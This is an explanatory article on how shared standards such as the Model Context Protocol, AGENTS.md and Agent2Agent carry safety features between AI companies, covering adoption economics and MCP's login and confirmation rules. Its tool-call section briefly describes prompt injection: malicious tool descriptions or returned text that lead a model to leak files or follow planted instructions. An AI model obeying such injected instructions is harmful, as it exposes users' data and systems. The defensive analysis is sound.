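# Shared technical standards among AI companies as a way to spread safety norms

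## What it means for a safety norm to spread through a standard

A technical standard is a documented, shared way of building, testing or describing a system. Because manufacturers follow common standards, a laptop from one company can connect to another company's Wi-Fi router. Competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies also share standards, including protocols that connect their models to other software, tests of what the models can do, and conventions for reporting on the models. Some of these standards contain measures to reduce harm. A company that adopts a rival's standard may adopt those measures too, so a safety practice that began in one company can spread to others without a new law. The company may also adopt only the part it finds useful and leave out the safety measures.

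### Standards, norms and features

Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that people who write about AI policy often don't make clear what they mean by "standards". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a narrow formal definition of a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved, that rests on consensus, and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (*standard*, 2013, in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary). ISO and IEC bring together delegations from many countries, each with an equal vote, and run a joint committee on AI. According to Fort, they typically revise a standard every five years, which is slow for AI.

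Other standards come from common use, without formal approval. Someone publishes a tool or a format, and enough people adopt it that using anything else becomes inconvenient. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example, along with PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for building AI models. A standard in common use can also gain formal status later. The C programming language began at Bell Laboratories and the PDF file format at Adobe, and ISO later adopted both. Many of the standards that AI companies now share began in common use, so the wide sense of "standard", which includes informal ones, is the useful one here.

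A safety norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible AI developer does, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A safety feature is a concrete element of a standard that is meant to reduce harm, such as a login requirement, a required test or a step where the user has to confirm an action. Unlike a norm, a feature is visible in a text or a product. A feature can spread even when the norm behind it hardly spreads at all. The norm behind a confirmation box, for example, is that people should stay in control of what software does for them, but a company may add the box because a specification calls for one, then design it so that users click through without reading.

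Three kinds of standard matter most between AI companies. One is the protocol, a set of rules that programs follow to exchange messages. The clearest example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and its main competitors have since adopted it. If a calendar service and a chat application both support MCP, the model in the application can look up appointments without custom code for that pairing. The specification also has principles on consent, including that users should agree before the model runs a tool.

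An evaluation format is a shared test, shared test software or a convention for reporting results. An early example is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which combines nine language tasks into one benchmark so that laboratories can compare scores. GLUE measures ability rather than safety, but a test of whether a model helps people make weapons could use much the same format. A company that ran such a test before each release would be following a safety norm.

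A disclosure practice is a convention about what developers publish about their systems. Cihon cites *Datasheets for Datasets*, a Microsoft practice of reporting a dataset's characteristics and potential bias. A more recent example is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

These kinds of standard differ in what happens to a company that departs from them. If a company gets a protocol's message format wrong, its product fails to connect and customers notice the same day, but a company that changes a test or omits a page from a system card still has a working product.

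Safety norms can also spread through voluntary commitments and regulation. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct, for example to test each new model before release. The company chooses the wording and can later withdraw the promise, with some damage to its reputation. Regulations are legally binding rules, with penalties for companies that break them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines compliance with a "standard" as voluntary and compliance with a "technical regulation" as mandatory, although lawmakers can make a standard binding by referring to it in a law.

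### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Whether a safety feature spreads through a standard depends partly on whether the specification requires, recommends or only permits it. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined words for these three levels, such as "must," "should" and "may," for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's protocols. Other specifications, including MCP's, have borrowed the definitions. An invented sentence about an AI application that can delete files illustrates the three levels.

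| Invented sentence | Position of a company that leaves the step out |
|---|---|
| The application MUST ask the user to confirm before it deletes a file. | Its product violates the specification. |
| The application SHOULD ask the user to confirm before it deletes a file. | Its product can still conform, provided the company had a valid reason and weighed the consequences. |
| The application MAY ask the user to confirm before it deletes a file. | Its product conforms fully. |

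SHOULD is stronger than in everyday English, since Bradner requires implementers to understand the full implications before choosing another course. But implementers judge their own reasons, and the definition doesn't require them to write those reasons down or show them to anyone. Under MAY, a product without an optional feature must work with a product that includes it, and vice versa, except for what the option itself provides. This is sensible engineering, but it means a company can leave out an optional safety feature and still connect to everyone else. The need to connect, which makes companies follow the rest of the protocol, therefore gives them no reason to include the safety feature.

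Bradner reserves MUST, the strongest word, for what products need in order to work together and for limiting behaviour that could cause harm. A confirmation step before deletion fits the second purpose, so the convention lets authors make safety features like this compulsory if they can agree to. In a mid-2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol, words such as MUST have their defined meanings only in capitals, and a lower-case "must" is ordinary English.

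Even a MUST in capitals only determines which products conform to the standard. The MCP draft acknowledges that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles. For example, the message that tells a server to delete a file can look exactly the same whether or not a person clicked "yes" first, so the server cannot refuse only the unconfirmed requests. The server can enforce a login requirement, because it can detect when a message lacks valid credentials. The other side of a connection can therefore partly enforce safety features that leave a trace in the messages, but not those that exist only between the application and its user.

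### Four steps from the text to a working protection

For a standard to carry a safety feature from one company to its rivals, four things have to happen in order:

1. The authors write the feature into the standard.
2. Rival companies adopt the standard, meaning that they announce support for it.
3. Those companies implement the feature, so that it is present in their products or practices.
4. The implementation works, and the company keeps it working.

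Press coverage is mostly about adoption, because companies announce it. Implementation is harder to see, because a firm can truthfully say it supports a protocol while its product leaves out every optional part and some of the recommended ones.

A product can also include a safety feature that protects nobody because it is switched off. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) distinguishes "MUST implement" from "MUST use". IETF policy requires every protocol to include strong security, but Schiller considers it completely reasonable for whoever deploys the product, which may be an entire enterprise, to switch the security off. The policy requires it anyway because designers often assumed that a protocol would run only inside a protected network, and by the time it ended up on the open internet, it was too late to add the missing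 security. The policy therefore ensures that protection is available, while whether deployers turn it on belongs to the fourth step in the scheme above.

Upkeep is also part of spreading a safety norm through a standard. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry foundation that hosts MCP, the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision refined its rules on authorization. A company that built to an earlier version gets those refinements only when its staff update the software.

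Losses at the later steps multiply. Take 1,000 companies and some invented round numbers, and suppose that the authors have already written the confirmation step into the standard. If 90% of the companies adopt the standard, 900 remain. If half of those implement the confirmation step, 450 remain, and if half of those implement it correctly, 225 do:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, or about 22%.

Counting only announcements would suggest 90% success. Persuading the last 100 companies to adopt the standard would, by itself, raise the protected share only from 22.5% to 25%, while raising implementation among existing adopters from half to 90% would bring it to about 40%. If a tenth of the working implementations lapse each year, the 225 become about 164 after three years. A standard that omits the safety feature contributes nothing to the protected share, however many companies adopt it.

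Real cases are more complicated in at least two ways. The share of companies that adopt a norm can differ from the share of people it protects. If one company serves half of all users and gets the confirmation step right, those users are protected whatever the other 999 companies do. The standard also may not be the reason a company built the step. Suppose that 75 of the 225 would have built it anyway, because their customers wanted it or their engineers thought it obvious. The standard then accounts for only the other 150. A claim that the norm spread *through* the standard depends on this last number, which nobody can observe directly.

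The other quantities are observable, but someone has to check them. A conformance check is a test, run by someone other than the implementer, of whether a company has followed the standard. Without one, outsiders can count the 900 announcements but can't tell which 225 products are sound. A gatekeeper, such as an app directory, can also enforce the standard by refusing to list products that fail a requirement.

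### The early case for standards in AI governance

Cihon made the best-known early argument for using standards in this way, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Cihon worried that countries competing for AI investment would relax their rules, and argued that AI governance could use existing international standards bodies without waiting for a new international agency. These bodies are experienced at getting experts to agree, and companies, governments and trade rules already spread their standards. For example, a certifiable ISO standard on information security had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries by 2017.

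The report also explains how a standard might change what people in a laboratory consider normal. An organisation that adopts one makes a public commitment and concedes that outsiders have a stake in how it works. Following the standard daily then makes a practice routine. One of Cihon's examples, a safety checklist inside a software package, is about as direct a case as the literature offers of a tool spreading a norm. The checklist prompts researchers to address risks before they can train a model. Everyone who uses the package sees it, including people who had never thought about safety and chose the package for other reasons.

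How far a standard can spread a safety norm depends on incentives. Cihon distinguishes "network standards" from "enforced standards". With a network standard, such as Wi-Fi, each company gains by doing what the others do, so once the standard exists, nobody profits from breaking it and nobody has to police it. An enforced standard deals with harm that falls on outsiders, such as pollution. Each company saves money by ignoring the standard whatever its competitors do, even if all would prefer that everyone complied, so an auditor, a customer or a regulator has to make compliance worthwhile.

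Cihon sorts whole standards into these two classes, but one document can contain both. MCP's message format behaves like a network standard. A confirmation step is much closer to the enforced kind, because it is somewhat inconvenient for the company and mainly protects other people. By Cihon's logic, the format should spread on its own and the confirmation step should lag behind it, even though both are in the same specification.

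Cihon had reservations about how much standards could achieve. Incentives weaken the further a standard's subject is from what customers buy, so he thought a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community. Standards that arise in the market also lack means of enforcement. The leading laboratories were mostly absent from the formal process. Only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into the ISO and IEC work on AI, and no leading AI organisation sat on the British one. ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, is the favourite success story, but its success was partial. It had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certification can cost over $100,000 for one facility, so companies will evidently pay for an enforced standard when certification improves their reputation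 with regulators. But the larger environmental problems remained, and Cihon warned against expecting more from standards for AI.

Later work has kept the argument and most of the doubts. Five years later, Fort found that standards bodies had mainly produced common terminology and general guidance, and little that addressed the most capable models. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, again propose using laws to settle what is acceptable and standards to show how a company complies. They also raise a difficulty that the older precedents did not have, because an AI standard has to cover how a model behaves, and a model can respond to a new prompt in ways that nobody tested when it was certified. The ISO security standard covers how an organisation manages its information, which is fairly stable.

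## Why competitors adopt one another's standards

Cihon's distinction suggests that a protocol's message format should spread more easily than a safety feature in the same document. The economics of compatibility explains why, and helps to work out when a company will adopt both.

### Network effects and compatibility

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studies products that become more valuable to each user as more people use them. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, whose owners can call more people when more households have one. It can also be indirect, as with a popular computer, whose many buyers attract people to write software for it. For AI protocols, the effect is mostly indirect. Each AI application that supports MCP gives software companies another reason to write an MCP server, the program that makes a tool or data source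 available through the protocol. Each new server then gives the makers of AI applications another reason to support MCP.

GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* quantifies how much a shared protocol reduces integration work. Connecting five AI applications to ten internal systems requires fifty custom integrations without a shared protocol, but only fifteen implementations with one, one for each application and system. Adding a sixth application then takes one more implementation instead of ten more integrations.

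The size of a product's network depends on which other products are compatible with it. Katz and Shapiro assume that a customer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own, y is the number of users the customer expects the network to have, and v(y) is the value those users add. This added value grows more slowly as the network gets larger. If two incompatible products are otherwise identical and both sell, their prices differ by the difference in v(y).

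In a hypothetical market, the leading company has 8 million users and its rival has 2 million. A product is worth $8 to each user when its network has 2 million users, $20 at 8 million and $22 at 10 million, so the leader can charge $12 more than the rival. If the two products become compatible, both belong to a network of 10 million. The leader's product gains $2 of value and the rival's gains $14, which eliminates the leader's $12 premium.

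Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society overall, while companies with small networks tend to favour it. Farrell and Klemperer concluded that dominant firms often earn more from incompatible products, and that firms probably seek incompatibility too often.

Companies that all want a common standard may still disagree about which one. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, compare the choice to a game in which both players gain from matching, but each gains a little more if the other gives way. A company may hold out for its own design because it has customers to protect, patents to license or a head start in building products. Rivals can resolve the disagreement by competing in the market, negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, or building converters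 between their systems.

Expectations also influence which standard wins. Farrell and Simcoe cite a mid-1980s model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which people adopt a technology one after another, and the outcome can depend on their initial beliefs. People adopt the standard they expect to win, which makes the expectation come true.

Economists disagree about whether this process selects good standards. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that ownership and contracts can address many network effects, and dispute the evidence that QWERTY locked typists into a poor keyboard layout. But they mainly question whether markets end up with the wrong standard, not whether each adopter can make a connecting protocol more useful to the next.

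A costly safeguard does not become more worthwhile to a company because its competitors have adopted it. If one company adds a confirmation step before its application deletes a file, a rival gains no more from adding one than it would have before. The rival does benefit somewhat from the first company's safeguard, since an accident in one application could frighten customers away from all of them. But it benefits whether or not it is careful itself, so it has no added reason to pay for its own safeguard.

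### A model of the choice

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A company gains n = 10 from being compatible with everyone else's products. A safety feature costs it c = 3, in engineering time and in customers who dislike the extra step, and brings it a private benefit of s = 1, perhaps through fewer complaints. The company doesn't count the harm that the feature prevents to other people.

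Suppose a company gains n = 10 from adopting a shared standard and s = 1 from implementing the safety feature in it, and the feature costs c = 3 to implement. If the company can't separate the feature from the standard, it adopts both when n + s ≥ c. Here 11 is greater than 3, so it adopts both, for a net gain of 8. If it can separate them, it implements the feature only when s ≥ c. Since 1 is less than 3, it adopts the standard without the feature, which raises its net gain to 10.

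Now add a gatekeeper, who catches an omission with probability q and cuts off the offender, so that the offender loses all of n. Leaving the feature out is then worth (1 − q)n on average, and implementing it is worth n + s − c. Implementing pays when

qn ≥ c − s,

which with these numbers means q ≥ 0.2.

| Situation | Net gain with the feature | Net gain without it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
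| Feature inseparable from the standard | 8 | 0, because it must forgo the standard | Adopts both |
| Separable, nobody checks | 8 | 10 | Adopts the standard, omits the feature |
| Separable, q = 0.1 | 8 | 9 | Adopts the standard, omits the feature |
| Separable, q = 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Breaks even; implementing just pays |
| Separable, q = 0.3 | 8 | 7 | Adopts both |

In this model, the company would accept a feature that cost up to 11 if it were bundled inseparably with the standard, but it would implement a separable feature voluntarily only if the cost were 1 or less. In practice, a feature is hard to separate when the other side of a connection can detect that it is missing, as it can with a login requirement but usually not with a confirmation step.

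Bundling is harder when a protocol is new, because few companies support it and n is still small. If n is only 1, then n + s is 2, and a company would reject a standard with a compulsory feature whose burden is 3. Designers who want adoption therefore have a reason to launch with few demands and add safeguards later, when n may be large enough for companies to accept the burden. But if products without the safeguard can still connect, the safeguard is separable, and companies can skip it and keep the benefits of the network.

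A larger network also strengthens the gatekeeper's threat. With n = 20, the gatekeeper needs to catch only one omission in ten, compared with half when n = 4. A gatekeeper who controls only a quarter of the original company's connections can take away 2.5 instead of 10, so it needs q = 0.8. If an offender can fix the omission and quickly regain access, the penalty is smaller, so the required q is higher.

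### How MCP spread

MCP is a useful test of the model, although it is one case, and companies' public statements are imperfect evidence of their motives. Anthropic launched the protocol in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described the problem as duplicated work, since every new data source needed its own custom connection. Anthropic released the specification with software kits for developers and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other popular systems. Early adopters therefore had something to connect to, so n was above zero from the first day.

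Anthropic originally designed MCP to let Claude's desktop application reach local files and simple tools, according to *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025). Authentication, which limits access to the right accounts, came later. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of MCP's Python components, told Olvera, "We could have been more deliberate about designing an authentication system." He doubted that Anthropic had any idea how successful MCP would be. The simpler explanation for the first version is that its designers didn't foresee how people would use it, though it also fits the pattern of a light launch.

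OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, announced its support for MCP on 26 March 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to demand, writing that "people love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK*. VentureBeat reported that MCP's developers had released a revised specification the same day. It added tool annotations, which are labels that tools supply to describe their behaviour, and an authorization framework based on OAuth, a common method for giving one program limited access to an account on another. Altman's post didn't mention these security improvements, though the timing could suggest that they persuaded OpenAI.

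Google followed in April. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP a good protocol that was "rapidly becoming an open standard for the AI agentic era". An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, often by operating other software. Hassabis's reason is close to a network effect, since a company has good cause to support a protocol it expects to become the standard. Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025) raised the question on 10 April of whether MCP had already become the standard in practice.

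Microsoft released an MCP server for controlling web browsers in March. On 19 May, Microsoft (2025) announced MCP support across GitHub, Copilot Studio, Windows 11 and several other products. It presented this as part of an "open agentic web" in which agents work across many companies' services. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub also joined MCP's steering committee and contributed an updated authorization specification, which lets people use their existing sign-in methods.

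Of these companies, Microsoft said the most about security. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) warned that OAuth was optional in MCP and that developers had adopted authentication inconsistently. It also warned that an attacker who hid instructions in an agent's input might be able to run code on the user's computer. Microsoft planned to limit its Windows registry of MCP servers to those that met a security baseline.

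The difference is probably in s. If an attacker takes over a Windows computer through a badly written MCP server, the customer is likely to blame Microsoft as well as the server's author. Microsoft also sells sign-in and security products to large organisations, so secure connections help it win business. If s were 4 and c were 3, a company would implement the feature without a gatekeeper.

OpenAI's decision is harder to reconcile with Katz and Shapiro's finding that companies with strong positions tend to resist compatibility. One likely explanation is that the network that mattered was the one of connected tools, where OpenAI had little to protect. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer on MCP's steering committee, told GitHub that AI platforms had tried their own plugins and extensions, "but they just didn't get much traction." Farrell and Simcoe offer another reason. Companies typically prefer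 to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and to leave room for differences where they have a technical edge. A shared connector makes OpenAI's models more useful, and OpenAI can still compete on the models themselves.

Authentication did spread, although more slowly than the protocol. According to GitHub, most MCP servers ran on the user's own machine before OAuth, which was awkward for large organisations. OAuth made it practical to run servers remotely and connect them to the organisations' existing sign-in systems. The safety feature therefore opened up a market, which a confirmation step rarely does. Even so, Colvin said in September 2025 that many servers were late in implementing authentication, but thought critics were making too much of delays of weeks or months and that MCP was moving "unbelievably fast compared to most protocols". Both observations fit the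 model, in which a feature with a large private benefit spreads but doesn't gain speed from each new adopter as the message format does.

*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reports that by December 2025 there were 10,000 active MCP servers and developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 97 million times a month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. That same month, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025) described MCP as a common standard. This is evidence that companies have adopted MCP, but not that they have implemented it.

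### The Agentic AI Foundation

A company that builds on a rival's protocol risks the rival later changing it to suit itself. Anthropic reduced that risk on 9 December 2025 by giving MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. In the launch announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), Swami Sivasubramanian, an Amazon Web Services executive, said that a home independent of any one vendor would let developers "invest confidently" in MCP. In the model, the donation makes n larger or at least more certain.

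Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the organisation. Anthropic contributed MCP; Block contributed goose, a framework for running AI agents; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The announcement listed 49 members. The eight in the top tier, called Platinum, were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership had grown to 146 by February 2026, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), and to more than 250 by August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

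Members' formal influence depends on how much they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists Platinum dues of $350,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Platinum membership is limited to eight places, each with a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free, but they have no vote or board representation.

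The board controls the budget, the recruitment of members and the approval of new projects. Each project keeps full autonomy over its technical direction, so the same maintainers still decide what goes into MCP, with proposals from the wider community. Their lead is David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who helped create MCP, and the steering committee has included engineers from OpenAI and Microsoft. Someone who wants to make a safety feature compulsory in MCP therefore has to persuade the maintainers, because a majority on the board wouldn't be enough.

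The foundation has other ways to influence safety. Its Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, sets the requirements for new projects to join, so it could ask for particular safeguards. Working groups on security and privacy, identity and trust, and other subjects send proposals to the board and the committee, but they can't rewrite a protocol themselves. Nalley, who chairs the board and works at Amazon Web Services, describes their task as generating proposals.

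Early results were mostly about making products work together. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display interactive elements such as forms and charts inside a conversation. They based it partly on OpenAI's software kit for apps, so by then each company was borrowing from the other. ChatGPT and Claude both supported the extension. Nalley credits the neutral foundation for this cooperation, although OpenAI and Anthropic engineers had worked together on MCP before the foundation existed.

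### AGENTS.md and Agent2Agent

AGENTS.md spread with hardly any safety content. OpenAI released it in August 2025 as a plain text file that developers put in a software project for coding agents to read. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the file can specify where the relevant code is, which commands to run and which files need special handling. By December more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it, and products including Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot supported it.

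A developer can use the file to tell an agent to stay away from a customer database, and clear instructions may well prevent some accidents. But the launch announcement mentions no specific safety requirement and presents the format as a way to make agents more predictable. Any safeguard comes from the person who writes the file, so the format can spread to every coding agent without spreading any particular safety norm.

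Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card before they delegate work. Google launched A2A in April 2025, five months after the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP connects an application to tools, while A2A connects agents to each other, so a company can support both. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) reported that Microsoft was doing so by May.

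When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, it said the protocol would let agents "securely exchange information". Google was therefore promoting security while companies were adopting the protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version, released in March 2026, added a stronger safeguard, signed agent cards, which let one agent verify another's identity cryptographically. By the time A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, more than 150 organisations backed it.

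Signed cards are more likely to spread with their protocol than a confirmation step is, because the agent on the other side can detect a missing signature and refuse to hand over the task. If many agents refused unsigned cards, a company would have to sign its own to connect with them. Otherwise, it could omit the signature and still connect. Payment safeguards are easier to leave out, because Google and PayPal are developing purchase approval as a separate protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol. It works alongside A2A, but a company can adopt A2A without it.

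## How safety features are written into the Model Context Protocol

MCP's maintainers have published five versions of their specification since November 2024. Each revision added to the rules on logging in, but the rule on human confirmation is the same in the latest version as in the first.

### One tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) divides a connection into three parts. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program. The client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a program that offers tools or data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) explains that one host can run several clients, so a chat program can use many servers at once.

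Suppose a user asks a chat program about the weather in New York. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) goes roughly as follows:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server replies with a description of one called "get_weather", which needs a city name or zip code.
2. The host passes the description to the language model, which decides to call the tool for New York.
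3. The client sends the server the tool's name and the location.
4. The server returns a short text: 72°F and partly cloudy.
5. The client passes the text to the model, which answers the user.

A confirmation box would appear between steps 2 and 3, inside the host, where the server can't see it. In step 3, the model might send out private information, for example if a dishonest server's tool description prompts it to include the contents of a file. In step 5, the returned text might contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the model to follow. To reduce these risks, the specification recommends that clients SHOULD show users what they are about to send and SHOULD check results before the model reads them.

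A server can be local or remote. The client starts a local server on the user's computer and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO), a basic channel between programs. It reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The login rules apply to remote servers. Local servers are supposed to take any passwords or keys they need from settings on the computer.

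### Adding a login

The first version of the Model Context Protocol did not yet include authentication and authorization in its core specification, but it allowed clients and servers to agree on their own methods (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). The table shows what later versions added.

| Version | Main change to login | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None in the core specification | Custom methods MAY be used |
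| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote connections | Authorization OPTIONAL; remote implementations that support it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules |
| 18 June 2025 | Each token is for one server | Clients MUST name the server; servers MUST reject tokens meant for others |
| 25 November 2025 | Applications identify themselves by a web address | SHOULD |
| 28 July 2026 | The login response identifies who issued it | Authorization servers SHOULD include this; clients MUST check it if present |

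Every version of the MCP specification since March 2025 has made login OPTIONAL, so a remote server that lets anyone in without one still conforms. If a company does want a login, the specification recommends MCP's version (SHOULD) but doesn't require it. The strict rules further down, including those with MUST, apply only to companies that choose both to have a login and to use MCP's version. Some of this latitude makes sense, since a public weather service may have nothing to protect, but the specification doesn't require a login for servers that hold private data either.

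### How one login works

Suppose an employee wants a chat program to read files on the employer's remote MCP server. The login goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token, the string of characters that grants access. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find its authorization server, which signs people in and issues tokens. The MCP server can also name the permission needed, such as reading files but not changing them.
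2. The client generates a long random secret, v, for this login only. It then computes c = H(v), where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.
3. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server and sends c along. The employee signs in and approves the access.
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
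5. The client sends the code and v to the authorization server, which computes H(v) and issues a token only if the result equals c.
6. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

Steps 2 and 5 are the one-time proof, called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which protects against theft of the code in step 4. The code passes through the browser, and another program on the computer may be able to intercept it. Without PKCE, the thief could exchange the code for a token and read the employee's files. With PKCE, the thief also needs v, which the client has kept secret. Seeing c in step 3 doesn't help much, because the thief would still have to guess v, which has 256 random bits and therefore 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

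MCP's rules on PKCE became stricter during 2025. The March authorization page already required all clients to use PKCE. By November, clients also had to check whether the authorization server supports PKCE, and refuse to continue if it doesn't advertise that support. An authorization server without PKCE therefore can't work with any client that follows the rule. In terms of the earlier model, companies that use MCP's login can't easily get the benefits of the network without the safety feature.

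### Closing the remaining gaps

PKCE protects the code, but not the token that the client receives in exchange for it. Anyone who holds the token can usually use it. For example, the employee might also connect the chat program to a calendar server run by a stranger. If the file server accepts any valid token from the company's sign-in system, the stranger might obtain one through the calendar connection and use it to open the files.

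The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol ties each access token to one server. A client has to name the server when it requests a token, and the server has to reject tokens that were not issued for it. The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog gives the purpose as preventing malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The authorization page for the same version also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service, which might wrongly assume that the server had checked it. The protection may not work if the authorization server is an older system that ignores the server's name. Clients must send the name anyway, so that the check can start working once the older system supports it.

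The November 2025 version changed how an authorization server identifies the application asking for access. The March and June versions had recommended dynamic registration, in which an application signs itself up automatically and receives an identifier. This was convenient because a chat program's developer can't know in advance every server that users will want. The newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, uses a web address as the identifier. The application's developer publishes a document at that address listing the application's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send login codes. The authorization server fetches the document and checks the application's request against it. An impostor can copy the application's name, but would need control of the web address to change the document.

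With the new method, the authorization server fetches data from an address supplied by a stranger, so an attacker could try to make it request pages inside a company's private network. Under the specification, authorization servers should guard against this.

The July 2026 version addressed confusion between authorization servers. A chat program with many connections may use several of these servers, and a malicious one could trick the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client would send v along with the code. Under the new rules, authorization servers SHOULD include their identifier in the login response, and the client MUST compare it with the identifier it recorded at the start. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog also requires clients to store their credentials separately for each authorization server and never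 reuse them with another.

Identity receives this attention because an MCP login can involve many parties. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment may connect a user, a host, and several clients and servers across different organisations. Ordinary web logins often involve fewer parties, and the people who run them tend to know in advance which services will connect.

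### What the specification leaves to the application

The specification sets much weaker requirements for interactions between the host and its user. It says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. The first version of the Model Context Protocol page on tools has the same sentence. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when the model uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations.

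The introduction to the first version sounded stricter than the detailed rules, which only recommended consent. It stated that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so it isn't binding. A company that read only the introduction could reasonably think that consent was compulsory.

The page on tools sets stricter rules for servers than for clients. Servers MUST check the inputs they receive, control access, limit how often clients call their tools and clean up their outputs. Clients SHOULD ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, set time limits and keep a log of tool use. The large AI companies mostly make hosts and clients, while thousands of smaller developers write servers, so the binding duties on this page fall mainly on the smaller developers. But these duties are vague, and it's hard to test from outside whether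 a server has "proper" access controls.

There is a decent case for using SHOULD rather than MUST. Some software agents run overnight with nobody present, and a MUST would put them in violation of the standard whenever they used a tool. A person who has to approve a hundred weather lookups will also probably stop reading the requests, including the one to delete a database. Bradner's definition of SHOULD allows for such exceptions.

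The same "SHOULD" recommendation on user confirmation covers both looking up the weather and deleting a database. The specification refers to "sensitive operations" but does not define them. A narrower rule might require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, but the client would need some way to recognise those actions before it sends the request. Tool annotations serve roughly this purpose.

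### Tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol added tool annotations and OAuth in March 2025, according to its changelog. Four of these labels describe a tool's behaviour, and each has a default that applies if the server's author omits it.

| Annotation | What it describes | Assumption if absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool only reads, without changing anything | It may change things |
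| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something | They may |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It may not be |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | It does |

A client that follows the protocol's cautious defaults will treat even an unlabelled calculator as a tool that could delete files and contact outside systems. This gives developers a reason to label their tools, because users may see fewer warnings for a tool marked as read-only. It also gives dishonest developers a reason to use false labels, and nothing in the protocol prevents a server from labelling a tool as read-only and then deleting the user's files.

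MCP's designers saw this problem before they added the labels. A post on the MCP blog, written nearly a year after the feature's release, recounts the discussion. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and requiring clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust.

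This distrust rule is a MUST, but the specification doesn't define which servers count as trusted, so a client that trusts every server its user installs might claim to follow it. The labels are therefore better at preventing accidents than attacks. If a company runs its own file server and labels the delete tool honestly, the client can ask for confirmation when the model picks that tool by mistake. A label from an unknown server shouldn't make the client any less careful.

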